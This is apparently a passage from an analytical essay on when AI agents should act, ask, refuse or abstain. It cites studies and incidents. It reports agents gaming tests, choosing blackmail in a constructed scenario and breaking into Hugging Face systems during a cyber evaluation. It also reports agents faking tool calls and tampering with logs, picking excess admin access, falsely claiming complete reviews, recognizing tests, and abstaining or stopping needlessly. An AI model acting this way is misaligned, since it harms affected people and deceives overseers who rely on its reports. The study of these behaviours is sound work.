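Gomez notes that the prompts told agents that reporting is always better than gaming the tests, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the reporting channel from that of this advice. She also tested only the eight of fourteen models that cheated on at least 8 percent of runs in a first screening. And she tested sound problems only without the reporting channel, so the study doesn't show how often agents would have filed needless reports, which a principal worried about lost work most needs to know.

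### A scenario with few acceptable options

A reporting channel had its largest effect in a more contrived setting. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, uses scenarios designed to leave an agent few acceptable ways to protect itself or its goal, with blackmail among its options. In an earlier study that she summarizes, Gomez ran ten models through a blackmail scenario of this kind. Adding a channel for escalating to a person reduced the rate of harmful actions from 38.73 to 1.21 percent.

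Because the scenario was otherwise the same, the missing option probably explains much of the behavior. The 38.73 percent depends on the facts and options the researchers chose, and a model may behave differently if it suspects a test, so the figure does not estimate how often agents blackmail people outside the experiment. The 1.21 percent also does not show that a channel would work as well in an office, where an agent may have learned from experience that nobody answers its reports.

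### Agents that exceeded their scope in 2026

The problem also occurs outside constructed scenarios. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Gomez, who draws on the investigations by OpenAI and others, some of the tasks were impossible as configured, and the agents looked for workarounds instead of reporting this. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of what the agents discussed on a message channel they had improvised.

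OpenAI's analysis lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as one of four patterns that contributed to the intrusion. A safe exit alone would probably not have been enough. Some agents had the correct answer but continued the intrusion for days because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. A person who read a report of this belief could have corrected it. OpenAI also found that probing outside the permitted area had increased during a training run that contributed to the model, because training rewarded it. An agent with such habits may ignore a safe exit.

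Gomez mentions two further findings from the same summer. Anthropic reviewed its past cybersecurity tests and found that Claude models had compromised real systems after explaining away signs that the targets were real. The UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested for cyber capabilities cheated.

Smaller versions of this happen in everyday work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three actions that an automatic check blocked inside the company. In one, Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public site, a worse option that nobody had thought to forbid. In another, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, but Claude chose a role with full administrative control.

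### Whether agents stop at the right time

Letting agents stop, ask or refuse helps only if they use those options well. Liu and colleagues tested whether they do, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In each pair, one task was sound and the other contained a single flaw that meant the agent should refuse or ask, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or conflicting evidence. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets every pair wrong.

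The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5 percent of pairs, and the average was 45.7 percent. Models acted correctly on 80.6 percent of the sound tasks but held back correctly on only 59.1 percent of the flawed ones. They were no more careful when their actions would change something. When a flaw appeared only during the work, 74 percent of failures came after the agent had seen the evidence.

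Agents failed to hold back properly in several ways. In 19.7 percent of the flawed tasks, the agent went ahead without mentioning a problem. In 17.8 percent, it took no harmful action but didn't say it had stopped, so the user would not know what was wrong. In 2.6 percent, it acted first and then claimed to have held back. Seven models, for instance, canceled a flight, which could not be undone, before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

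A principal needs a model's scores on both sound and flawed tasks, because two models with nearly the same overall score can differ on each. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted correctly on 90.5 percent of sound tasks and held back on 65.4 percent of flawed ones, while Claude Opus 4.7 acted correctly on 76.5 percent and held back on 79.0 percent. If one task in ten is flawed, Opus is the better choice only when a wrongful action does more than about nine times as much harm as an undone task. The true threshold is probably higher, because some of the failures on flawed tasks were silent halts that harmed nobody.

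Newer Claude and Gemini models are better at holding back than earlier ones, by 13 and 22 points respectively, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models are better at acting but worse at holding back. The tests include models released up to spring 2026, so later ones may do better.

### When it pays to ask

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a theory of when an agent should let a person decide. The agent is a robot that wants what its human principal wants but is unsure what that is. It has a plan worth *U* to both of them, but it doesn't know *U*. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off and get 0, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the principal either allows the plan or switches the agent off.

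If π(*U*) is the probability that she allows a plan worth *U*, the agent's gain from waiting is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0).

The left-hand term is the plan's value when the principal filters it, and the right-hand term is what the agent can get by deciding alone. A principal who always judges correctly allows exactly the plans with positive *U*, so waiting for her decision is never worse than deciding alone. It is strictly better whenever the agent thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. Her decision gives the agent free information, which can't lower its expected payoff.

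The gain from waiting depends on how unsure the agent is. If its beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, waiting for a perfect judge adds 0.40. With a standard deviation of 0.5, waiting adds only 0.004, because the agent is almost certain that the judge would approve.

People also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that with bell-shaped beliefs the gain becomes

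Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here μ and σ² are the average and variance of the agent's beliefs about the plan's value, π′ measures how strongly the principal's approval responds to that value, and *C* is the event that she overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is what the agent gains because her judgment depends on the plan's value. The second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random. An autonomous car that drives a toddler to preschool should therefore not offer the child an off switch, since there is little uncertainty about what the car should do and the child's decision would give it almost no information. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the result as a warning about an agent that is too certain of what the human wants and knows she is irrational.

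The best level of uncertainty for an agent is the one that the evidence justifies, so a designer can't solve this by making the agent as unsure as possible. An agent that underrates its own knowledge often waits when it should act, and the loss grows with the number of actions it could choose from.

The game assumes that the agent shares the principal's aims. The cheating agent in the repair example does not, so it would see her decision as an obstacle. The game also assumes that the agent can learn only from her. If it could learn the answer elsewhere, it might prefer to disable the switch, learn, and then decide. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking to many steps, but the agent's reason to ask comes from the rewards it has learned rather than from doubt about what people want.

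### People who approve almost everything

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default to approve each action. By Anthropic's count, users approve 97 percent of these requests. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and replaced one request per session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6 percent of the time. They blocked about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

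The off-switch game shows how little such a reviewer adds. Suppose a plan is worth 1 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1, so acting without asking yields 0.4 on average, and reviewers wrongly block 3 percent of good plans, in line with the overall rejection rate.

| Who reviews the plan | Share of harmful plans blocked | Expected payoff from asking | Gain over acting at once |
|---|---|---|---|
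| A perfect judge | 100% | 0.900 | 0.500 |
| The average tester | 13.6% | 0.441 | 0.041 |
| A tester after 50 requests | 5% | 0.398 | −0.002 |
| An automatic check as good as Anthropic's | 89% | 0.818 | 0.418 |

After 50 requests, asking is slightly worse than acting, even without counting the interruption. The last row is based on Anthropic's automatic check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands, but the rate of wrongly blocked actions is an assumption.

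Anthropic sells the product that includes the automatic check. The testers had no code of their own to protect, so real users may be more careful. In real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, the company also found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automatic check. Users had chosen their own settings, so other differences between the two groups of users may explain part of the gap.

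People do use their judgment when a request deserves it. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of its requests to take a single action. Someone who is asked rarely, and about things that matter, is likely to judge better than someone who has to click through dozens of prompts.

### Which questions to discourage

The strongest argument for restricting questions is that each needless one makes the person worse at checking the next. A simpler problem is that an agent may ask for something it could have found out itself if interrupting the user doesn't lower its own utility. Suppose looking up a fact lowers the agent's utility by 0.1 in effort, and asking lowers the user's by 0.3 in lost time. The agent asks, although their combined utility would be higher if it looked the fact up.

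Banning all questions would make the agent look up such facts, but also guess at things only the user knows. Deducting 0.3 from the training reward for each question avoids the guessing. The agent then looks up a fact if doing so lowers its reward by less than 0.3, and otherwise asks. Szalay's fine on the middle option works the same way.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives an idea of how many questions fall into each group. It lists the most common reasons why Claude Code stopped during its work:

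| Reason for stopping | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To let the user choose between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% |

Only the second reason clearly includes information the agent might have found by working harder. The others mostly concern the user's wishes or permission. Some questions about these are unnecessary, for example when either approach would do, but the agent could not answer them by investigating further.

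Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty, but acknowledges that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The data come from one company's products, and Claude itself classified the reasons for the stops.

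Other figures suggest that agents could do more without asking. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Experienced users let the agent run without approvals in more than 40 percent of sessions, compared with about 20 percent for new users. They also interrupt it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in.

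Whether a mistake can be undone also matters. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 percent of agents' actions through its public interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A principal could therefore let an agent ask for approval only before irreversible actions. She would need a reliable way to recognize them, since the agents in Liu and colleagues' tests were no more cautious about actions that changed something than about those that didn't.

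### A middle option between complying and refusing

The question of middle options also applies to refusals. Developers long trained models either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how this fails for requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details in response to one neutrally worded request but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information.

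OpenAI's replacement adds a middle option, which it calls a safe-completion. The model may answer fully, give general guidance without the dangerous details, or refuse with a reason and an alternative. In the reinforcement learning stage, each response receives a reward of

r = h × s,

where *h* measures how helpful the response is and *s* how well it follows the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a full answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, a general answer 0.6 and 1, and a bare refusal 0.1 and 1. Their rewards are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, so the model learns to give the general answer. If it could only answer fully or refuse without explanation, the same reward would favor the full answer. Removing the middle would make this model less safe.

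Human reviewers compared the two kinds of training on 2,000 real requests about illicit behavior. The first two rows of the table are for models that differed only in their safety training.

| Model | Responses judged safe | Judged more helpful than its counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental model, trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
| Experimental model, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3, trained to refuse | 85% | 32% |
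| GPT-5 Thinking, safe-completions | 90% | 56% |

The remaining mistakes were also less serious. On requests related to biological risks, 42.7 percent of o3's unsafe responses could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7 percent of GPT-5's. But in the controlled pair, automatic grading found slightly more unsafe responses to openly malicious requests about illicit behavior, though Yuan and colleagues say these were probably less severe. OpenAI tested its own method, and its reviewers relied on their own judgment without access to its safety policy.

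An uninformed manager builds the medium plant to avoid studying the market, but a model that gives a partial answer has to work out which parts are safe. Refusing everything that looks suspicious takes less thought, so a principal who removed the partial answer to make the model more diligent would be removing the option that needs the most care. In a similar direction, *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the boundary at which a model refuses but steers its refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

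### What developers' rules say

Developers' published rules mostly give agents an alternative to acting. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and it encourages other developers to do the same. It treats an agent's decision to stop as a form of oversight, alongside permissions and human review.

Anthropic now relies less on people for routine approvals. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans use the automatic check by default. If the check blocks an action, Claude can look for a safer way or ask the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve each action. This limit matters because an agent that is blocked repeatedly is the most likely to find a harmful action that the check doesn't block. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes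 changes to production systems themselves.

OpenAI's policy on illicit requests, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, is based on whether a response would make harm materially easier. The model may give a general overview of a sensitive subject, but it should politely refuse anyone who states an intention to do harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also proposed rewarding agents during training for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely. An honest report would then earn some reward, as the repair example requires. But the reward has to depend on the task actually being broken. From the start of training, Zhang and colleagues gave their search agent a small fixed reward for abstaining, and it abstained on almost every question. A coding agent that earned credit for any report of a defect could similarly learn to report defects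 everywhere.

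## Telling real investigation from the appearance of it

An agent who may no longer say "I don't know" will give more answers, and one who earns credit for reporting defects will report more of them, even if neither investigates more. To find out whether a restriction worked, the principal has to compare what the agent does with and without the restricted option.

### Running the comparison

1. She collects tasks like those the agent will face, including some that she knows have no answer, in roughly the proportion that occurs in practice. She can make one by removing the decisive page from a file.
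2. She decides by lot which tasks the agent does with the option and which without it. A person remembers a task he has done before, so she needs similar tasks or separate groups of people. An AI agent can do every task both ways in fresh sessions, several times each, because its results vary between attempts.
3. She records effort, right answers, confident wrong answers and the harm they do, each separately.
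4. She puts a value on each result and subtracts the cost of the effort, including her own time spent checking.

A single measure can easily be misleading. In the laboratory committees, compulsory voting led people to buy more information but also to cast more uninformed votes. Combined scores have the same problem. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), the best score on a new version of the AA-Omniscience test was 54. If the scoring has not changed, a model could get that score with 54 right answers out of 100 and no errors, or with 77 right answers and 23 errors.

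The next table shows a comparison on 100 invented tasks, 70 of them solvable. As in the search example, a right answer is worth 1 to the principal, a wrong one −3 and an "I don't know" 0. Each search subtracts 0.02 from her payoff.

| | 70 solvable tasks, may abstain | 70 solvable tasks, may not abstain | 30 unanswerable tasks, may abstain | 30 unanswerable tasks, may not abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
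| Searches | 100 | 250 | 50 | 100 |
| Right answers | 40 | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| Confident wrong answers | 4 | 8 | 3 | 30 |
| "I don't know" | 26 | 0 | 27 | 0 |
| Value of the answers | 28 | 38 | −9 | −90 |
| Cost of the searches | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Net result | 26 | 33 | −10 | −92 |

The ban makes the agent search more than twice as much, but it lowers the principal's result over all 100 tasks from 16 to −59, because the agent now gives a confident wrong answer to every question that has no answer. On solvable tasks, the agent's accuracy rises from 57 to 89 percent, and the principal gains 7 even after the cost of searching. If she had tested only those tasks, she would keep the ban.

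The ban gains her 0.1 on each solvable task and loses her about 2.7 on each unanswerable one, so it is worthwhile only if fewer than about one task in 28 is unanswerable. She needs a good estimate of that share, and she can't get one from a test made up only of questions with known answers.

She should also ask how many of the 22 extra right answers came from investigation. If every question has two possible answers and the four extra errors were unlucky guesses, about four of the extra right answers were probably lucky guesses. That would leave about 18 that came from investigation.

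### Why experts hide their ignorance

Planting unanswerable questions can also change how honestly people answer. *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2018) studies experts who want to look competent. In its model, some questions cannot be answered by anyone. A competent expert learns whether a question can be answered and, if so, what the answer is, while an incompetent one learns neither. The principal hears the expert's report, makes her decision and then judges how likely he is to be competent.

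Suppose that half of the experts are competent, 30 percent of questions are answerable, and each question has two equally likely answers. The table gives the probability of competence that an expert without an answer can expect her to assign him if she believes experts are honest.

| What the principal checks afterwards | Expert without an answer | If he admits it | If he guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
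| Whether the answer was right | Competent or incompetent | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Also whether the question was answerable | Competent | 0.50 | 0 |
| Also whether the question was answerable | Incompetent | 0.35 | 0.15 |

If she checks only the answer, a lucky guess convinces her that the expert is competent. An unlucky guess reveals that he didn't know, which an honest answer would also have revealed. Guessing is therefore worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.41 = 0.71, compared with 0.41 for honesty, so nobody says "I don't know".

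This argument depends on the principal not treating a wrong guess as proof of incompetence. Backus and Little rule out that inference because competent and incompetent experts who lack an answer have exactly the same reasons to guess, so a wrong guess can't distinguish them. They acknowledge that under a looser definition of equilibrium she could threaten to treat it as proof anyway, and honesty would sometimes be possible.

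If she also learns whether the question was answerable, the two kinds of expert no longer face the same choice. A competent expert who finds no answer knows that she will learn the question was unanswerable, so he can safely admit he has no answer, while a guess would be exposed. An incompetent expert doesn't know whether the question was answerable. A guess helps him only if it was and he guessed correctly, which happens 15 percent of the time.

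Everyone is honest under both checks only if the share of answerable questions is at most

θ/(θ + ω),

where θ is the share of competent experts and ω is the probability of the likelier answer. In this example the limit is one half. If 70 percent of questions are answerable, as in the table of 100 tasks, there is an equilibrium in which competent experts are still honest but incompetent ones admit their ignorance only one time in five.

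Checking answerability alone can be enough if the expert also cares a little about the quality of the decision, though the limit is then lower, at θ/(1 + θ), or one third here. If he cares only about his reputation, the principal learns something about his competence but nothing about the answer, because an expert who knows the answer gains nothing by revealing it. No check is needed if the expert cares enough about the decision, which in this example means about 2.4 times as much as he cares about his reputation.

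A principal who can't judge whether a question had an answer can ask other experts, who may be able to tell without working it out. Backus and Little suggest that firms with difficult questions may therefore do better to have experts manage other experts than to judge them by results, but they don't test this.

### Agents that report checks they did not make

The experts in this model can guess, but they can't pretend to have done particular pieces of work, as AI agents often do. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service or a check of a collection of mathematical proofs. Each task required the agent to read a set of files small enough for the model to take in at once. They compared the agent's final report with the log of its actions, counting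 a file as read if even one line found only in that file had reached the agent.

In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. The table shows what it reported and how often it missed defects the researchers had planted in the files.

| What the agent did | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
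| Left files unread and did not mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Of the incomplete reviews, 80.4 percent were misleading because the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the gap. The rate ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna.

The agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed the most defects, partly because many of them were checking proofs, where the defects were harder to find. A principal who graded reports by the number of defects found would therefore have ranked the honest ones last. Training models on grades like these discourages honesty.

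In a further experiment with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues required the main agent to hand parts of the review to subagents working under it. This made complete reviews more common, but 83 to 100 percent of the incomplete ones, depending on the model, were still misleading.

These rates come from demanding tasks that the researchers adjusted, mostly by testing them on Claude Opus, until they produced the behavior. A language model classified the reports, but the record of which files the agent had opened came directly from the log. Five tasks are too few to estimate how often agents misreport ordinary work.

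Training models to report failure honestly may not solve the problem. Smyth and colleagues recount that OpenAI traced false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. In response, OpenAI trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. Yet 93.6 percent of the incomplete reviews by the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading. This may be because the reviews were long but possible, and learning to admit that a task is impossible doesn't necessarily teach a model to admit that it stopped early.

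### What a log can and cannot show

An agent's log is better evidence than its report, but the principal has to check more than the number of actions in it. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), on agents in the earth sciences, describes an agent that downloaded the same temperature data five times and computed nothing from it. In another run, 35 percent of the actions were duplicates or repeats of failed attempts. The project now fails any run in which an agent retrieves data three or more times without computing a statistic from it. It also checks references against the search results, after an audit found that 7 of the 21 references in one literature review had never appeared in anything the agent retrieved.

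*Beyond fabrication* (2026) distinguishes numbers that an agent never produced from numbers that it produced but reported for the wrong experiment. A check that only looks for the number somewhere in the log would miss the second kind, so the principal has to trace the number to the experiment that the report names.

The agent must also be unable to alter the log. Smyth and colleagues report that in the Hugging Face incident, some agents expected the scorer to read their logs and tried to tamper with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

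Even a perfect log does not show whether the agent reported its judgment honestly. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may faithfully report a mistaken judgment or make a correct claim that it judges to be false. A principal who wants to know whether a ban made the agent investigate can ignore this question, because the log is enough to check the work.

### What published honesty scores measure

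Developers publish honesty scores in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The press article *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (soundtech2, 2026) describes the first four measures in the next table. Smyth and colleagues mention the last one, which Anthropic uses for its Claude 5 models.

| Measure | What it tests | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
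| Factual hallucination | Whether the model invents facts or admits ignorance | False claims about its own work |
| Input hallucination | Whether it pretends to have a tool or invents a file's contents | Having a tool and not using it |
| False premises | Whether it corrects a user's mistake | False claims that the user did not prompt |
| MASK | Whether it contradicts its own stated belief under pressure | False claims without pressure, and sincere errors |
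| False completion claims | Whether it reports unfinished work as finished | Finished work that was careless |

hugobowne's *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that earlier Claude models often wrote out invented tool results, as if they had run a command or queried a database. Mythos Preview instead said that it lacked the tool. It handled requests with missing context correctly 93.8 percent of the time, up from 80.8 percent for the best earlier model, and matched the earlier best of 95.4 percent on MASK.

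These are Anthropic's own figures, and they provide little evidence about long tasks. Smyth and colleagues tested later Claude models and found that at least 59 percent of the models' incomplete reviews were misleading. These agents had stopped reading even though nobody had put pressure on them or taken away their tools.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) includes tests called "Blocker Deception" and "Broken Search Tool", which, judging by their names, examine what a model reports when something prevents it from doing its task. Such tests come close to measuring what a principal needs to know before she forbids an agent to stop. But an agent that stopped early has to admit that it could have done more, without the obvious excuse of a broken tool.

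According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, the independent testing company Gray Swan found cheating in 0.8 percent of cases for GPT-6.2 Astra over 25 scenarios, and in 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A low rate is reassuring only if the model behaves the same way outside the test.

### Agents that recognize a test

Many models can tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real users, and asked which were which. Given a random test record and a random real one, each model had a 76 to 89 percent chance of rating the test record as more test-like, where guessing would give 50 percent. In each of the three commercial families they tested, the newest model did best.

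This measures whether models can recognize a test when asked, not whether they think about it while working or change their behavior. Developers therefore also look for remarks about being tested in a model's written reasoning, but Li and colleagues call these a lower bound on recognition, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a study of signals inside a Claude model that suggested recognition in about 26 percent of problems from a standard coding test and in under 1 percent of real conversations. Such signals reveal recognition that the model doesn't state, but finding them requires access to its internals.

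The evidence on whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior is mixed. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models misbehaved more after researchers removed their awareness of being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. These results are compatible if models' statements about being tested don't reliably show whether they recognize a test.

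*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

The planted tasks are the weak point in the principal's comparison, since a file with a missing page may look artificial. Suppose the agent in the table of 100 tasks says "I don't know" to 27 of the 30 unanswerable questions, but does so for 12 of them only because it recognizes a test, and would answer those 12 confidently in real use. If it may abstain, her result in real use is −20 instead of 16. Banning abstention then lowers her result by 39 instead of 75. The ban is still a bad idea, but the test makes the option to abstain look almost twice as valuable as it is.

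She can reduce this error by making the test resemble real work. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) recommends realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal a test. It also reports that OpenAI monitors models during internal use as well as testing them. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on that model's safety report, says Anthropic used trial runs inside the company and simulated environments that it believed the model could not distinguish from real use. The results looked good, but their reliability depends on whether Anthropic was right that the model could not tell the difference.

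A principal without such resources can find requests in her own records that turned out to be unanswerable and mix them into the agent's ordinary work. She can then check the logs of a random sample of real tasks, since an agent that investigates only when it expects a check will do less on tasks it thinks are routine. The same method suits people, who also take more care when they know which file is the test.
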